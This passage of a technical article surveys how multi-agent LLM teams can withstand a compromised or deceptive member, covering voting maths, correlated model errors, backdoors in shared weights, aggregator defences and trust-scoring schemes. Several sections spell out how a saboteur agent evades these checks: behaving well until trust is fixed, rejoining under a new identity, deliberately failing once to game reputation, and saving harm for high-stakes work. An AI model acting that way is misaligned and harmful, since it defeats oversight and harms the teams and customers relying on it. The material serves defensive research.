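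AgentVerse was also tested on the arithmetic questions with two faulty members at once. With rewritten instructions, the team scored 14% when the solver and critic were faulty and 2% when the solver and planner were. With corrupted messages, the scores were 14% and 12%, a difference of one question in 50. The direction is the same each time, but these are small tests on an old model, and neither Camel nor MetaGPT is a hierarchy with a single hub.

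An orchestrator helps only if it recognises bad work and acts on it, so it does not always stop a faulty worker. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain et al., 2025) tested teams of four specialised agents on ten models, with one agent instructed to sabotage the work. Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded in 43.6% of tests when an orchestrator ran the team, and in 47.4% both when the agents took turns in a fixed order and when each agent chose who would act next. The gap was much larger for some models and did not always favour the orchestrator. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded in 34% of tests under the orchestrator and 70% when agents chose who acted next, but with GPT-4o the figures were 38% and 28%.

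When every member is equally likely to fail, concentrating the links on one member looks less attractive. In *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each agent had a probability p of giving a random answer in any round of a discussion. The researchers measured a team's resilience as

$$R=\frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp,$$

where F(p) is the team's accuracy at failure rate p. This is the average accuracy over all failure rates, divided by the accuracy with no failures. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 80% at p = 0 to 20% at p = 1, the average would be 50% and R would be 0.625.

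Teams with more agents and more links generally had a higher R. In one comparison, a hierarchy with several layers did better than a layout with one central agent, although both had the same instructions and the same numbers of agents and links. This fits the explanation above, since no single failure in the layered team cuts off as many members from good information as the central agent's failure does. But the comparison covered only one pair of layouts under random failures, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who lies.

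Whether a hierarchy is the safer choice therefore depends on how likely the hub is to be the compromised member. Suppose a flat team loses 10 points whichever member is faulty, while a hierarchy loses 5 points to a faulty worker and 50 to a faulty hub. If the hub is the faulty member with probability h, the hierarchy's expected loss is

$$5(1-h)+50h=5+45h.$$

The hierarchy's average loss is below 10 points only if h, the chance that the faulty member is the hub, is below 1/9, or about 11%. In a team of four where each member is equally likely to be faulty, h is 25% and the hierarchy loses about 16 points on average. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with measured losses. An attacker who can choose a target will choose the hub, so a designer who relies on a hierarchy has to make the hub much harder to compromise than the workers. One way is to keep it away from web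 pages and other text that outsiders can write.

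## When do extra members protect the team?

Extra members protect a team when several of them do the same task separately and tend to make different mistakes. Even then, three voters are too few if one of them always votes wrong, because together they do worse than a single honest member working alone.

### Majority votes against one liar

Suppose the billing team has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an invoice function rounds correctly. Each honest member is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. One compromised member always votes for the wrong answer. Every vote counts equally, and an honest counter reports the majority answer.

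In a team of three, both honest members must be right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In a team of five, at least three of the four honest members must be right:

$$4\times0.8^3\times0.2+0.8^4\approx0.82.$$

For any odd number of voters n and honest accuracy p, the team is right with probability

$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-1-k}.$$

| Voters | All honest | One always wrong |
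|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.819 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.944 |

With three voters, the formula gives p², which is below p unless the honest members are never wrong. A team of three therefore cannot do better than a lone honest member, however accurate its honest members are. Five voters do better only if p is above about 0.77, so honest members who are right 80% of the time are just accurate enough. If they are right 60% of the time, the team needs eleven voters to do better.

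### Programs that fail together

The table assumes that honest members make mistakes independently. Engineers once made the same assumption about N-version programming, in which several people each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

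All 27 programs passed 200 acceptance tests, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the million test cases that followed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would be expected to fail together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but several students forgot to check for one of the two. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that it is useless, and they tested only one problem.

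In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They report that failures coincided among 48 programs on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs had computed the wrong kind of circle. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three.

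Those figures are for honest programs. If a saboteur that always failed replaced one of the three, the vote would fail whenever either honest program did. The average would then be between 387 and 775 failures, no better than one honest program alone.

### Why more copies stop helping

Suppose 10% of questions contain a trap that every copy of a model falls for, such as a misleading line in the specification. On the other questions, each copy is right 8/9 of the time, independently of the others. Each copy is still right 0.9 × 8/9 = 80% of the time overall. The table shows how often a team with one liar is right.

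| Voters, including one liar | Independent mistakes | Shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.711 |
| 5 | 0.819 | 0.843 |
| 7 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| 9 | 0.944 | 0.893 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.900 |

Small teams do slightly better with the trap because honest copies are more often right at the same time and can then outvote the liar. Teams of seven or more voters do worse with the trap, and adding copies can never raise a team with the trap above 90%.

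*Odds Law* (2026) makes a useful distinction between causes of shared mistakes. If a shared cause makes the vote noisier but leaves each member more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough group still finds the right answer. The ceiling appears when the shared cause makes most members wrong, as the trap does. Either way, n members whose mistakes have a correlation of γ give a vote share about as steady as that of

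$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent members. In the trap example, γ is 0.44, so even an unlimited number of copies is worth only 2.25 independent voters by this measure.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Real panels of different models come close to this example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The last four judges added the equivalent of only 0.22 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. Unanimous votes were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of the shared mistakes may come from the questions, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100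 people chose, and people often disagreed.

When a question has more than two possible answers, language models that get it wrong tend to choose the same wrong answer, so honest members may outvote the liar less often than they would if their mistakes were scattered. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer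 on 98.4%.

Asking one model several times adds even less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematics and code. Three samples from the same model were close to identical, and a majority vote among them reduced the average loss by only 0.001. For different models, the correlation between their underlying tendencies to err, ρ, was about 0.6. In a simple version of their model, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

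$$\varepsilon_\infty=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, voting can reduce the error rate from 20% to about 14%, but no further.

Using different models improves a vote more than using different prompts. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs in five languages with three styles of prompt. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent mistakes would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures were also more alike on unusual inputs, where checking one program against another would be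 most useful.

Copies of one model can complement each other if they work from different inputs. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that used the same model but received different examples and information. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's mistakes were unique to it, and their majority vote was more accurate than any one of them.

Members can also lose their independence by reading each other's answers before they vote. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), Bajaj, Singh and colleagues passed loan applications along chains of four agents. When the models had at least 70 billion parameters, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. Even a highly capable fourth agent adds no protection if it repeats the first agent's answer.

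Adding members to an open discussion can make matters worse. In *Who's the Mole?* (2025), a covert saboteur subtly misinterpreted programming tasks, and the team's accuracy fell from 0.56 with three members to 0.31 with six. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), by contrast, reports little damage at any team size when a saboteur argued for the worst possible ranking of survival items. The two studies differ in both the task and the type of sabotage. A team that compromises between rankings dilutes an extreme one, whereas a plausible misreading of a specification can spread from member to member.

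### One flaw in shared weights

Every copy of a model has the same weights, the parameters it learned in training, so a backdoor in the weights is in every copy. Suppose a team of seven decides by majority vote, and a hidden instruction has a 10% chance of hijacking any given member. If the members' weaknesses are independent, the chance that it hijacks at least four is about 0.3%. If all seven run on the same weights and read the same text, the chance could be close to 10%, because an instruction that works on one is likely to work on the rest.

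A designer should therefore count models as well as members. Nine voters might run on three models, three voters to each. If one model is flawed and its three copies always vote wrong, at least five of the six honest voters must be right for the majority to be correct. If each honest voter is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the probability of that is 0.66, barely more than for three voters with one liar.

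A misaligned model raises the same concern. If training gave it a goal that conflicts with the team's, its copies would probably share that goal and could vote the same way without communicating. This is an inference from how copies work, because the studies above measured honest mistakes rather than sabotage. The studies also don't show how often models from different companies fall for the same attack.

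### One deceiver among seven models

In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested a layered mixture of models with one deceptive member. Three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a seventh, the aggregator, combines the second layer's answers into a final answer.

For 805 general requests, a judge compared the team's answers with those from an older GPT-4 model, and the researchers corrected the win rates for length. Llama-3.1-70B won 38.1% of these comparisons alone and 49.2% as the aggregator of an honest team. With one deceiver in the second layer, the win rate fell to 37.9%, so using seven models was no better than using Llama-3.1-70B alone.

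The other task was 500 difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts that the aggregator could not see. In the worst case, each reader had only part of the text, and one second-layer member ignored the first layer's output and argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% that the same aggregator, Mixtral-8x22B, scored by guessing without help.

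Splitting the text among the readers made the team more vulnerable. With Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator and a deceiver that read the first layer's answers, accuracy was 87.8% when every reader had the whole text and 80.2% when each had only part of it. Honest teams scored about 97% either way, so a test without a deceiver would not have revealed the weakness.

The deceiver's position matters too, but the effect depends on what the deceiver reads. Wolf and colleagues placed three deceivers in different layers and gave every reader the whole text. In the table, a misinformed member treats a wrong answer as right, and an opposing member also attacks the right answer.

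| Position of the three deceivers | Accuracy, misinformed | Accuracy, opposing |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 66.7% | 23.2% |
| Second layer, reading the first layer's answers | 87.2% | 64.2% |
| Second layer, ignoring those answers | 32.0% | 9.0% |

Honest answers from the first layer seem to make deceivers in later layers more truthful. A deceiver that ignores those answers does the most harm when it is right next to the aggregator. A determined saboteur would presumably ignore them, so the last row is the safer one to rely on.

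Removing the deceiver worked better than keeping it for its part of the text. In the worst case above, accuracy rose from 44.3% to 89.4% when the aggregator received only the two honest answers. A real team would probably lose more by removing a member. In this experiment, the researchers had told the honest readers which answer was right and asked them to argue for it. Two members who had to work out the answer themselves might have needed the deceiver's pages.

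### Defences inspired by Venetian elections

For centuries, Venice chose its leader, the doge, by alternating votes with random draws, which made it hard for any one family to control the result. Wolf and colleagues borrowed the idea for the aggregator and tried four defences on the worst case. Three of them use clustering, which sorts answers into two groups by similarity of meaning.

| Defence | Accuracy | Uses of the aggregator |
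|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 1 |
| Run the aggregator on every subset of the three answers, then vote | 61% | 7 |
| Do the same, but cluster the results and combine the larger group | 80% | 8 |
| Cluster the three answers and tell the aggregator the groups | 55% | 1 |
| Cluster the three answers and drop the smaller group | 82% | 1 |

Simple voting over subsets probably did poorly because the deceiver's answer appears in four of the seven possible subsets. Dropping the smaller group was the most accurate method and one of those that needed the least computation. On the general requests, it brought the win rate back to 50.2%, slightly above the honest team's 49.2%.

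However, with three answers, this method always drops at least one, even when nobody is lying, and a dropped answer may come from the only member that noticed a problem. If two members share a flaw, the method discards the honest member's answer. Telling the aggregator about the groups avoids this but recovered little, which suggests that the model could not reliably judge which group to trust.

### Duplicated work and divided work

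These defences need several answers to the same question. In the billing team, each coder writes a different function, so the planner has nothing to compare Coder 2's work with. A third coder that took over a share of the work would make the team faster but no safer. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes a defence in which a manager gives each subtask to a group of agents and uses the answer that is closest in meaning to a large enough share of the others. This defence relies on most of the group being honest, so it cannot help when a malicious agent has a subtask to itself.

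Suppose instead that three coders each write the invoice function and the team runs all three versions on the same invoices. Coder 2's totals would be a cent lower than the others'. The team would notice the difference even if it had no test for rounding and didn't know the right total. A tester or final reviewer can also protect divided work, but only against faults it recognises.

Dividing the evidence among members can prevent them from checking each other's claims, even when they all discuss the same question. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), each GPT-4.1 agent received part of a news article, except for one malicious agent that received false information instead. The model identified every falsehood when it had the full article, but 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained false information. No honest agent had enough evidence to check the false claim alone, although the honest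 agents had enough between them. A safer design gives at least some members overlapping evidence, which requires extra reading.

### What each extra member costs

N separate versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, although language models have made each version much cheaper. The benefit shrinks with each addition. In the voting example with one liar and independent mistakes, each extra voter adds about 9 percentage points between three voters and five, 4 between five and seven, and 2 between seven and nine. With the shared trap, the gains are 7, 2 and 0.6 points. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge, for roughly three times the work.

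Discussion takes more messages than separate votes. If every member writes to every other, five members send 20 messages per round and nine send 72. Each added member also gives an attacker another way in. If each member has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 14% with three members to 37% with nine. A majority vote can tolerate one compromised member, but customers' card numbers are exposed as soon as one member that can read them is hijacked.

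A team can keep costs down by duplicating only its most dangerous tasks, which Knight and Leveson thought was the most likely use of the method in practice. Where stopping is safe, two versions may be enough. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever the results differed. Similarly, the billing team could have two coders running on different models each write the invoice function, and hold the release if any total differs. A lone saboteur could then delay the release, but could get a wrong total through only if the honest coder made the same mistake.

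## How should each member's influence depend on trust?

A member should gain influence by being right on work that someone can check, and lose it quickly when its answers turn bad. In tests, trust weights of this kind greatly reduced the harm from a member that misled its team from the start. But when an attacker behaved well until the team stopped updating its weights, the team did far worse than with no weights.

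The majority votes in the previous section counted every member equally, which wastes information if some members are much more accurate than others.

### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose a team must answer a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely at the start. If a member is right with probability p, its vote for "yes" is p/(1 − p) times as likely when the answer is yes as when it is no. If members make mistakes independently, the team can multiply these ratios, or add their logarithms. The most accurate rule therefore gives each vote the weight

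$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total. The weight is 2.20 for a member that is right 90% of the time, 1.39 for 80% and 0.41 for 60%. A member that is right half the time gets no weight. Below that, the weight is negative, so a "yes" from that member counts as evidence for "no".

Three members with 60% accuracy have a total weight of 1.22, so one member with 90% accuracy outvotes all three, and would outvote five. This weighting is the best rule while the accurate member is honest, but an attacker that hijacks that member controls every decision. The table shows how often this team of four is right under three ways of counting the accurate member's vote.

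| Weight of the accurate member | Team is right if that member is honest | Team is right if it always votes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, 2.20 | 90.0% | 0% |
| Capped at 1 | 86.4% | 21.6% |
| Same as the others, with a coin toss for ties | 75.6% | 43.2% |

The formula can account for the risk of compromise, but a small risk does not change who decides the vote. If the accurate member has a chance q of being compromised, and always votes wrong when it is, its overall accuracy is 0.9(1 − q). It still outvotes the other three unless q is above 1/7, or about 14%. This maximises accuracy on a single question, but over many questions even a 5% risk of compromise means a 5% chance of getting every answer wrong. A cap lowers accuracy by 3.6 points when the member is honest, which may be worth accepting to avoid that.

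Adding the weights also overcounts copies of one model, because their mistakes are not independent.

### Learning weights from mistakes

Designers rarely know each member's accuracy, and hijacking can change it overnight. The weighted-majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1989, learns the weights instead:

1. Give every member a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and choose the answer with the larger total.
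3. Once the right answer is known, halve the weight of every member that was wrong.

Whenever the team is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part reduces the total to at most three-quarters of what it was. With n members, the total after M team mistakes is therefore at most n(3/4)^M. A member that has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^m, which cannot exceed the total. Rearranging gives

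$$M\le\frac{m+\log_2 n}{\log_2(4/3)}\approx2.41\,(m+\log_2 n).$$

If the best of four members makes three mistakes, the team makes at most 12, however many questions it answers. This limit holds even if the other three members are all compromised and coordinate their answers. It is consistent with the limits on Byzantine agreement because here a trusted counter keeps the weights and learns the right answer after every question.

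The bound is weaker when even the best member often errs. If that member makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 questions, the team could make 245. A gentler penalty, such as a 10% cut in weight per mistake, works better if the team also follows one member picked at random in proportion to the weights. The expected number of mistakes is then at most about 119.

Counting mistakes ignores how much each one costs. A saboteur in the billing team could be right about 1,000 spelling questions and wrong about one large payment, and it would lose only half its weight, after the money had gone. Another version of the algorithm cuts weights in proportion to the loss, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. With four members and a weight that halves after the largest possible loss, the team's expected total loss is at most 1.39 times the best member's, plus 2.8 times that largest loss. If one payment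 can lose $1 million, the guarantee allows an extra $2.8 million, and a $10 mistake would barely change the weights because it is so small on that scale.

### Credibility scores from a judge

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested a similar idea on language-model agents. Each agent starts with a credibility score, typically 0.5. After every question, its score c becomes

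$$c\,(1+\eta\,k\,r),$$

where r rates the team's answer from −1 to 1, k is the agent's contribution to that answer, and η sets how fast scores change. With η = 0.2, for example, an agent responsible for half of a very bad answer drops from 0.5 to 0.45. The method has no bound like the one for weighted majority. When agents talk to one another, a language model also has to judge how much each of them contributed.

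The main tests used teams of five small models, three of them hostile. On school mathematics problems, using the scores raised the accuracy of a Llama 3.2 team from 23% to 43% in one structure, and that of a Qwen2.5 team from 65% to 75.5% in another. Plain majority voting did even better on these problems. A vote can succeed against a hostile majority only if some of the hostile members answer correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that hostile agents sometimes switched to the correct answer during discussion, which a determined attacker would not do.

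The credibility scores depended on the quality of the judge. When a 3-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 54%. On 50 programming problems, which even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, a single agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved 12% or 16% after discussion. A stronger judge might help, but the researchers acknowledge that it might then be simpler to give the judge the task.

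In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) use several evaluators instead of a single judge. Several workers answer separately, and the evaluators score every answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a geometric median and picks the highest-scoring answer. It doesn't track workers' reputations, so a saboteur cannot build one up.

With a single overall score, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Suppose two honest evaluators score an honest answer at 70 and 75 points and a false answer at 30 and 35, while a hostile evaluator scores them at 0 and 100. The false answer wins by 55 to 48 if the scores are averaged, but the honest answer wins by 70 to 35 if the median is used. This protection requires most evaluators to be honest, and it fails if the honest ones overlook the same flaw. Jo and Park also used stronger models as evaluators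 than as workers, so it is again unclear why the evaluators should not do the work themselves.

### Confidence that members report themselves

The easiest way to set trust weights is to ask each member how sure it is. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CP-WBFT on this idea in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. Every agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters. The number of supporters only breaks ties, so an answer from one agent with a confidence of 1 beats an answer from six agents with 0.95.

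The paper reports that this method withstands six faulty members out of seven, but the "faulty" members were weaker models that answered as well as they could. In the test of self-reported confidence, one agent ran on GPT-4o mini and six on GPT-3.5. In a fully connected group, 70% of the agents' first answers to mathematics questions were right. If all six "faulty" agents had been wrong every time, at most one in seven answers (about 14%) could have been right. The classical limit, which requires that fewer than a third of members be faulty, covers members that may lie in any way, including about their confidence, so these results do not overturn it.

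Each task also had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues had picked because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. After the exchange, 90% of the agents' answers to the mathematics questions were right, but only 30% were right on a task about responding appropriately to requests that may sound unsafe. Although no agent was deliberately giving wrong answers, accuracy on that second task fell from 17% to 4% when a weak model was at the hub of a star network.

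A second version replaces the agents' self-reports with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether its answer is right. With the probe, the fully connected group reached 100% on both tasks. A probe is harder to fool than a self-report, but it requires access to the model's internals and training on answers labeled right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested it on weak models, not on models that were trying to deceive.

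### Scores that each receiver gives

An agent can also ignore its neighbours' claims and judge their answers itself. Lee and colleagues call their version of this Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent first answers the question alone and uses its own model to score that answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps, six times in the experiments:

1. Send the current answer to all neighbours.
2. Score each neighbour's answer with its own model.
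3. Among the neighbours that score below its own answer, drop the f lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
4. Write a new answer after reading the remaining ones and their scores, and score it.

Suppose f = 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. It drops the last three. If it had scored its own answer 0.3, it would have dropped only the one scored 0.2. An agent that is less confident in its own answer therefore keeps more of its neighbours' answers.

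The steps resemble the trimming rules for numbers and need a similarly robust network. Lee and colleagues prove that if no agent has more than f unreliable neighbours, every answer that survives the filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent assigns these scores itself, so the proof does not guarantee that the surviving answers are right.

In the main tests, the team had four stronger honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one attacker that always claimed full confidence. The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents, including the attacker, before and after they exchanged answers in a fully connected group.

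| Questions | Models of honest agents | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 mathematics | GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| 500 mathematics | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| Five full commonsense sets | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.7% → 34.7% | 46.9% → 48.9% |

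The most striking result comes from the smallest sample, where each question accounts for more than 3 points of the score. The new method still did better on the full sets, by 14 to 17 points.

Lee and colleagues tested their own method against a rival with a known weakness, using an attacker that exploited that weakness. The attacker sent a weak model's answers with a false claim of confidence, and Self-Anchored Consensus ignores such claims. An attacker that wrote wrong answers to look convincing to the scoring model would be a harder test. The researchers also warn that an overconfident honest agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

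They also tested four honest agents running the recent model GPT-5.6-sol, alongside three attackers, on competition mathematics. The honest agents answered every question correctly at first. After the exchange, they were right 10% of the time under CP-WBFT and 93% under Self-Anchored Consensus. The new method prevented a collapse in accuracy, but the honest agents would have done better by keeping their first answers. Six rounds of exchange also take 13 model calls per agent, or 91 for a team of seven, to answer one question.

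### Questions with known answers

If the team's owner knows the answers to some questions, it can use those questions to check members directly. Abedini and colleagues tested this in the discussions described earlier, in which an attacker tried to talk honest agents out of correct answers. The owner set each agent's trust weight and displayed it beside the agent's messages. The other agents had instructions to follow the most trusted answers, even against a simple majority.

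In the warm-up scheme, each agent first answers ten test questions. Its trust weight is then fixed at the square of its accuracy, so an agent with 80% accuracy gets 0.64. Squaring is more cautious than the logarithmic formula. For example, an agent with 90% accuracy gets 0.81, so three agents with 60% accuracy can outvote it with a total of 1.08.

In the random-check scheme, every agent starts with a weight of 0.5, and the owner updates the weights on a random fifth of the questions. A third scheme combines the two. The table shows how often the attacker turned an honest agent's correct first answer into a wrong one. In the last two columns, the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly before starting to mislead the others.

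| Model | No trust weights | Warm-up | Random checks | Warm-up, attacker behaves first | Both schemes, attacker behaves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 35% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 5% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 16% | 46% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 7% | 12% | 73% | 22% |

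Fixing trust weights after a warm-up worked best against an attacker that misbehaved from the start, but did very badly against one that waited until the warm-up was over. The waiting attacker earned a perfect weight of 1, so honest agents that had missed a few test questions were told to trust it over one another. Random checks undid much of the damage, but on average they only brought the team back to the level of one with no trust weights.

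Abedini and colleagues assumed that this attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up, which they describe as the worst case. However, a different attacker could be harder to catch than theirs. The owner checks only the answer an agent gives before the discussion, so an attacker could answer correctly then, pass every check, and mislead its teammates afterwards.

### Betrayal after good conduct

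To see how much harm a good record allows, it helps to use a standard formula, the Beta reputation. It starts with one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act, written Beta(1,1), and adds the real ones as they occur. After g good acts and b bad ones, trust is

$$T=\frac{1+g}{2+g+cb},$$

where c is how heavily a bad act counts. A new member has a trust of 0.5. After 50 good acts, this rises to 51/52, or 0.98.

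If good and bad acts count equally (c = 1), this member's trust falls below one half at its 51st bad act. If each bad act counts tenfold, it falls below one half at the sixth. A longer record still allows more harm. After 500 good acts, trust falls below one half at the 501st bad act with equal counting and at the 51st with tenfold counting.

A team can also let old evidence fade, which helps it notice a betrayal but also helps the traitor regain trust. If each new act reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, even the longest record counts for no more than ten recent acts. Seven bad acts in a row then bring trust below one half, even if good and bad acts count equally. If bad acts count ten times as much as good ones, a single bad act is enough, but the next good act brings trust back above one half.

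*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta reputation with a heavier penalty for bad acts, though the paper does not give the penalty's value. A small language model first screens each instruction that one agent sends another. If the instruction looks doubtful or harmful, a jury of agents with relevant expertise votes on whether to block it. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust multiplied by its self-reported confidence, so a hostile juror could gain influence by claiming certainty. The outcome changes the sender's trust, and the system isolates any agent whose trust falls below 0.3.

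Li and colleagues tested this with agents that wrote code normally until a trigger made them send harmful instructions. The system blocked an average of 92.4% of attacks across four agent frameworks and five models, compared with 48.7% for an earlier defence that judged each interaction separately. The attacks drew on a standard collection of openly harmful requests, which are probably much easier to recognise than subtle sabotage such as an invoice function that rounds down by a cent.

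Isolation can be slow. In a run of 100 turns, one saboteur had attacked by turn 7, but its trust did not fall below 0.3 until turn 69. Until then, the team had to rely on screening each instruction.

Trust records protect a team only if its owner controls who can join, because a saboteur that can rejoin under a new name may not need to rebuild its reputation. With Beta(1,1), a newcomer starts at 0.5, so an agent whose trust has fallen to 0.4 gains by rejoining. DynaTrust starts every agent at 1.0, so the same agent would gain even more there.

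### Reputation that varies by skill

An agent's good record in one kind of work may be a poor guide to how well it does another. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) analysed results from 14 agents that used simulated apps for tasks such as making payments and managing a phone. The best agent for payments was not the best for phone tasks. Giving every task to the best agent overall produced an average score of 0.743, while choosing the best agent for each app produced 0.784. Part of this small gain may be luck, because the agents were chosen and scored using the same results. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.01.

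Separate records for each skill leave little evidence in each. A team can therefore borrow evidence from related skills at a reduced weight β. With n₁ attempts and an average score s₁ in the skill it needs, and n₂ attempts with an average of s₂ in a related skill, an agent's trust is

$$T=\frac{n_1s_1+\beta n_2s_2}{n_1+\beta n_2}.$$

In simulations where the agents were very different, the skills were related and there was one observation per skill, borrowing cut the average loss due to choosing the wrong agent from 0.176 to 0.107.

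However, the formula can give full trust to an agent that has never attempted the skill in question. In that case n₁ = 0, so β and n₂ cancel out and T = s₂. In the billing team, a coder that has formatted one report perfectly and never handled a payment would get full trust for payments, ranking above a colleague that has handled 24 payments with a few mistakes.

Xia and Wang showed the effect on real data by adding an attacker with perfect results in a note-taking app and no experience of phone tasks. The system gave it the phone tasks, and the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0 to 0.94. One easy success was enough, so limiting how much evidence an agent could collect did not help. Lowering β did not help either.

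A simple rule reduced the attacker's gain to zero by preventing an agent from borrowing evidence for a skill until it had attempted that skill. The attacker could get round the rule by failing one phone task on purpose and then completing 64 easy ones. With β = 0.1, its trust would then be 6.4/7.4, or about 0.86. After two failures, 64 easy tasks were no longer enough. A team could require several successes in the skill itself, but a capable new member would then wait longer for its first important job.

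### What honest members pay for their mistakes

Any rule that quickly cuts a compromised member's influence also cuts the influence of honest members that err. With only ten warm-up questions, for example, an honest agent that is right 80% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, which would cut its trust weight from 0.64 to 0.36 or less. If the weights are then fixed, the agent can't regain trust by answering later questions correctly.

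Li and colleagues measured the cost of zero tolerance by isolating agents after a single failed check.

| Policy | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Zero tolerance | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The tests included five ordinary tasks for every attack. In a workload of 500 ordinary tasks and 100 attacks, zero tolerance would block two or three more attacks than DynaTrust but complete 92 fewer tasks. That could still be worthwhile if one attack could expose every customer's card number.

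A heavy penalty has a similar cost over time. If a member errs in a share e of its acts and each error counts tenfold, its trust in the long run approaches

$$\frac{1-e}{1-e+10e}.$$

DynaTrust removes a member whose trust score falls below 0.3. An honest member that errs in one act out of five ends up at 0.29 and is removed, while a saboteur that does harm in one act out of six settles at 0.33 and stays, because the score depends only on how often a member errs or does harm. A penalty that grew with the possible harm would separate the two better, since honest mistakes fall on trivial and important work alike, while a saboteur can save its harmful acts for the most important work.

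## Can teammates identify the compromised member and recover?

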